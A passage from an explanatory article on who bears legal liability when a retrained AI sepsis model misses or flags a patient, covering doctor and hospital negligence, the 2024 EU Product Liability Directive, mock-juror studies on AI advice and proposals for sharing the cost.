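| Doctor | The care of a reasonably competent intensive-care doctor, whatever the score | Vital signs, test results, notes, and the times when the doctor viewed the score and ordered antibiotics |
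| Hospital | Reasonable care in choosing the threshold, checking the update and training staff | Local test results, threshold changes, committee minutes and training records |
| Maker | A reasonably safe product and adequate warnings about changes | Test results for both versions, release notes and earlier reports of missed patients |

The doctor's best defence is that surgery can also cause fever, fast breathing and confusion. The low score adds little to that defence. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 4% had sepsis, compared with 2% of those the model did not flag. A patient with a low score therefore still had half the average risk, which is a poor reason to withhold antibiotics from someone with several warning signs. But a doctor on a night shift could hardly have known that last month's retraining had made the model worse for surgical patients.

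The hospital could be liable in two ways. As the doctor's employer, it usually has to pay for the doctor's negligence, which lawyers call vicarious liability. It may also have been negligent itself. Raising the threshold was defensible, but the hospital should have rechecked the threshold after the update, in case the new version gave lower scores in general.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* notes that if a facility customises an algorithm, the version that harms a patient may differ from the one the maker supplied, and the facility could then also be responsible.

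The family would find it hard to prove a defect from one missed patient, because every sepsis model misses some. They would need to compare the old and new versions across many patients. If the old version caught 60% of septic surgical patients and the new one only 45%, they would have a much stronger case, especially if the maker knew about the drop and didn't tell the hospital.

Under the US "learned intermediary" doctrine, which comes from cases about medicines, a manufacturer has a duty to warn the doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risk for each patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that this fits generative AI badly, since the developer is often better placed than the doctor to detect an error. The same problem arises with a retrained sepsis model. The maker may send its release notes to the hospital's technical staff, and the doctor who relies on the score may never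 see them.

Even when a breach or defect is clear, the family must show that the delay caused the death. Suppose 20 of every 100 such patients die if they receive antibiotics promptly and 25 die if treatment starts six hours late. The delay causes five of those 25 deaths, so prompt treatment would have had a one-in-five chance of saving this patient. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not could reject the claim on those figures, although some US states allow claims for a lost chance of survival.

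The investigators' score of 34 also needs checking. Staff often enter measurements late, so the record may now contain results that were missing when the model scored the patient. To compare the versions fairly, investigators need the exact inputs available at the time, a working copy of each version and the hospital's tuned parameters. Without them, the maker can argue that the update made no difference.

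### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to bring a claim like this one against the maker. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software.

Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Product-safety law is the first test of whether retraining a model counts as substantial. If that law sets no threshold, retraining counts only if it creates or increases a risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment. A maker that planned for annual retraining could therefore argue that an old model remains under the old rules.

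*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the weaknesses of the older European approach to product liability, which English law still follows. Under this approach, software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product. Courts also judge a product as it was when the maker supplied it, so they do not consider its later updates or learning.

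Under the new directive, a maker normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If a product is meant to prevent harm, they must consider any failure to do so, which could help the family of a patient whose sepsis a model failed to detect.

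The family would need to show that the new version was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The old version's higher score would not be enough by itself, since under the directive a product is not defective solely because a better one, including a different version, is already available or comes later.

The family would have more help in getting the evidence. Once they had shown that their claim was plausible, a court could order the maker to disclose relevant test results, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker failed to disclose them, the court would presume that the product was defective. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if the family showed that it was likely but faced excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The maker could then try to disprove what the court had presumed, for example with figures on how many patients die despite prompt treatment.

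If a defect in the tool and a third party's conduct, such as a doctor's mistake, together cause an injury, the maker still owes the patient or family the full amount, though it may be able to recover some of the money from others under national law. A contract between the maker and the hospital cannot limit the patient's rights.

Local tuning affects who counts as the manufacturer. If the original manufacturer authorised the hospital's changes, those changes remain within its control and it is still responsible for them. Anyone who substantially modifies a product without that authority, and then puts it on the market or into service, legally becomes its manufacturer. This rule could apply to a hospital that retrained the model on its own, but a public hospital might argue that it was not acting commercially.

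The directive doesn't cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which is left to national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such fault-based claims easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A family that can't show a product defect therefore still has to rely on national law. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, EU doctors generally answer for failing to take due care, not for a device's technical errors as such.

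### When the alert was right

Now suppose the new version gives the same patient a score of 48 and the alert appears. The doctor examines the patient, still blames the operation and dismisses the alert, so the antibiotics are again six hours late.

The family now has a weak claim against the maker, because the model detected the sepsis. They could argue that constant false alarms had taught staff to ignore it, but the maker would answer that the hospital chose the threshold. The family's argument is stronger against the hospital, particularly if the hospital's own figures showed that staff received more alerts than they could check.

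Most alerts are false, so the court would ask whether dismissing this one was reasonable given what the doctor knew then. The doctor is not negligent merely because the alert turned out to be right. A note such as "wound clean, lactate normal, repeat in one hour" would help the doctor's defence a great deal if the doctor then repeated the test. Under the federation's policy, doctors should generally reject advice only when following it would fall below the standard of care.

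Under Italian law, the doctor could be liable in both versions of the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues, 2026), written by intensive-care and legal specialists, says that negligence can arise from uncritical reliance on a tool and from an unjustified refusal to use a validated one. A sepsis model that has not been tested on local patients might not count as validated, so the hospital's test results could also help defend the doctor.

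It is easier to prove that someone wrongly ignored an alert than that someone wrongly trusted a low score. The records show when an alert was dismissed, the score and who dismissed it, but they may not show whether anyone saw a low score. Doctors who fear a lawsuit may therefore treat every flagged patient, which would protect them but give many patients antibiotics they don't need.

### Whom mock jurors blame

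Many more malpractice claims settle than reach a jury, but lawyers negotiate settlements according to what they think a jury would do. Researchers have used written cases about cancer and radiology to study how people judge doctors who receive AI advice. The cases do not cover sepsis or intensive care, but they show how this advice can change people's judgments.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 US adults recruited in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a case in which a doctor treated a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same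 decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Higher ratings mean less blame.

| Treatment the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
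| Nonstandard | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, a doctor scored 1.22 points higher for the same treatment if the AI agreed with it, whether or not it was standard. Giving standard treatment raised the score by only 0.68 points. Jurors therefore seem to treat the AI's agreement as evidence that a decision was reasonable, even when the patient comes to harm.

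By 2023 the benefit of the AI's agreement among US adults had fallen to 0.42 points. People may have become more used to AI making mistakes, but recruitment also differed, so the two experiments can't establish why the benefit fell. Both sets of researchers excluded many participants who failed comprehension or attention checks, though Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern when they included them.

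A second group of experiments more closely resembles the missed sepsis alert. In a May 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

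| What participants heard about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overruling a correct AI increased the blame in both cases. Making the same mistake as the AI made no clear difference unless participants also heard that the AI rarely missed anything. The false-alarm rate could therefore be valuable evidence for a doctor who dismissed a sepsis alert. In the 10,000-patient example, 87% of flagged patients had no sepsis, compared with the 50% figure given to participants. The cancer results suggest that such figures won't always help much.

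How the doctor used the AI also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment on the brain-bleed case, in which 282 participants judged either a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, or one who had read it twice. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed the first radiologist and 53% blamed the second. An intensive-care doctor who examines a patient and writes down an opinion before opening the score might gain similar protection, but these experiments did not test such a case.

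Real jurors would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other. They might also hear claims against the hospital and the maker. Participants in these experiments judged only the doctor, so the results can't show how a jury would divide the blame.

### Do clinicians carry too much of the blame?

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", who absorb the legal consequences of software they can't inspect or control, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Tom Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests.

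The argument is mainly about whom it is easiest to sue. A claim against the maker needs costly technical evidence of a defect. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence and a shorter chain of causation, and the employer's vicarious liability ensures that someone can pay. The doctor could then ask the maker for a contribution, but would have the same difficulty proving a defect, and the maker may have excluded such claims by contract.

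A doctor's employer may pay for an error through vicarious liability, but this depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can still harm the doctor professionally and personally. It also argues that makers have little reason to improve a product beyond what is profitable if someone else pays for its errors.

A stronger reply is that whoever decides at the bedside must stay answerable for the decision. Only that person can examine the patient, order another test or notice that a score makes no sense. A doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to check it, and experiments have shown that doctors often miss its errors. The medical boards apply the same principle to every other tool a doctor uses.

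This reply is convincing for mistakes a doctor could have caught. In the first version of the invented case, the doctor saw three warning signs and should answer for ignoring them. The reply is much less convincing if the patient looked well and the only clue was a score that the retraining had lowered. Ehrenfeld suggested that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. By that test, the maker should answer for the poor update, the hospital for not rechecking its threshold, and the doctor for responding to how the patient looked that night.

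### Ways to share the burden

Contracts are the quickest way to share the cost, because they don't need a change in the law. A hospital could require the maker to announce each update in advance, keep every version and its test results, and pay for harm caused by a defect. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large record-system company. A contract between the hospital and the maker also doesn't help a patient who can't prove a claim against either.

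Another option is to place more liability directly on hospitals. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a system-based approach to negligence might be better for patient safety than one that starts with an individual's fault. In the invented case, the family could then sue over the whole chain of decisions without first proving the doctor was careless. The hospital would have a strong reason to test updates, and it already holds most of the records. But it can't inspect a proprietary model much better than its doctors can, so it would need a right to recover money from the maker.

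Insurance could spread the cost further. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to pay into a shared scheme that covers harm related to AI. Patients might be paid sooner, and doctors might face fewer accusations. The scheme would need to charge companies more if their models cause more harm, or careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Setting those charges would require reliable figures on the cases missed by each version of a model, which few hospitals collect.

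The new European directive allows a narrower kind of fund. Member states may compensate people injured by a defective product, preferably without using public money, if nobody is liable under the directive or if the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. Such a fund could help if the maker of a sepsis model went bankrupt, but not if an acceptably safe model missed a patient.

Lawton and colleagues also suggest that, instead of recommending a treatment, the software could predict the results of several options or highlight the most relevant data, leaving the decision to the doctor and patient. They argue that doctors could more fairly accept liability for decisions they understood and controlled. However, in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians made better decisions with a simple recommendation than with less prescriptive advice, so this design could also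 lead doctors to make more mistakes.
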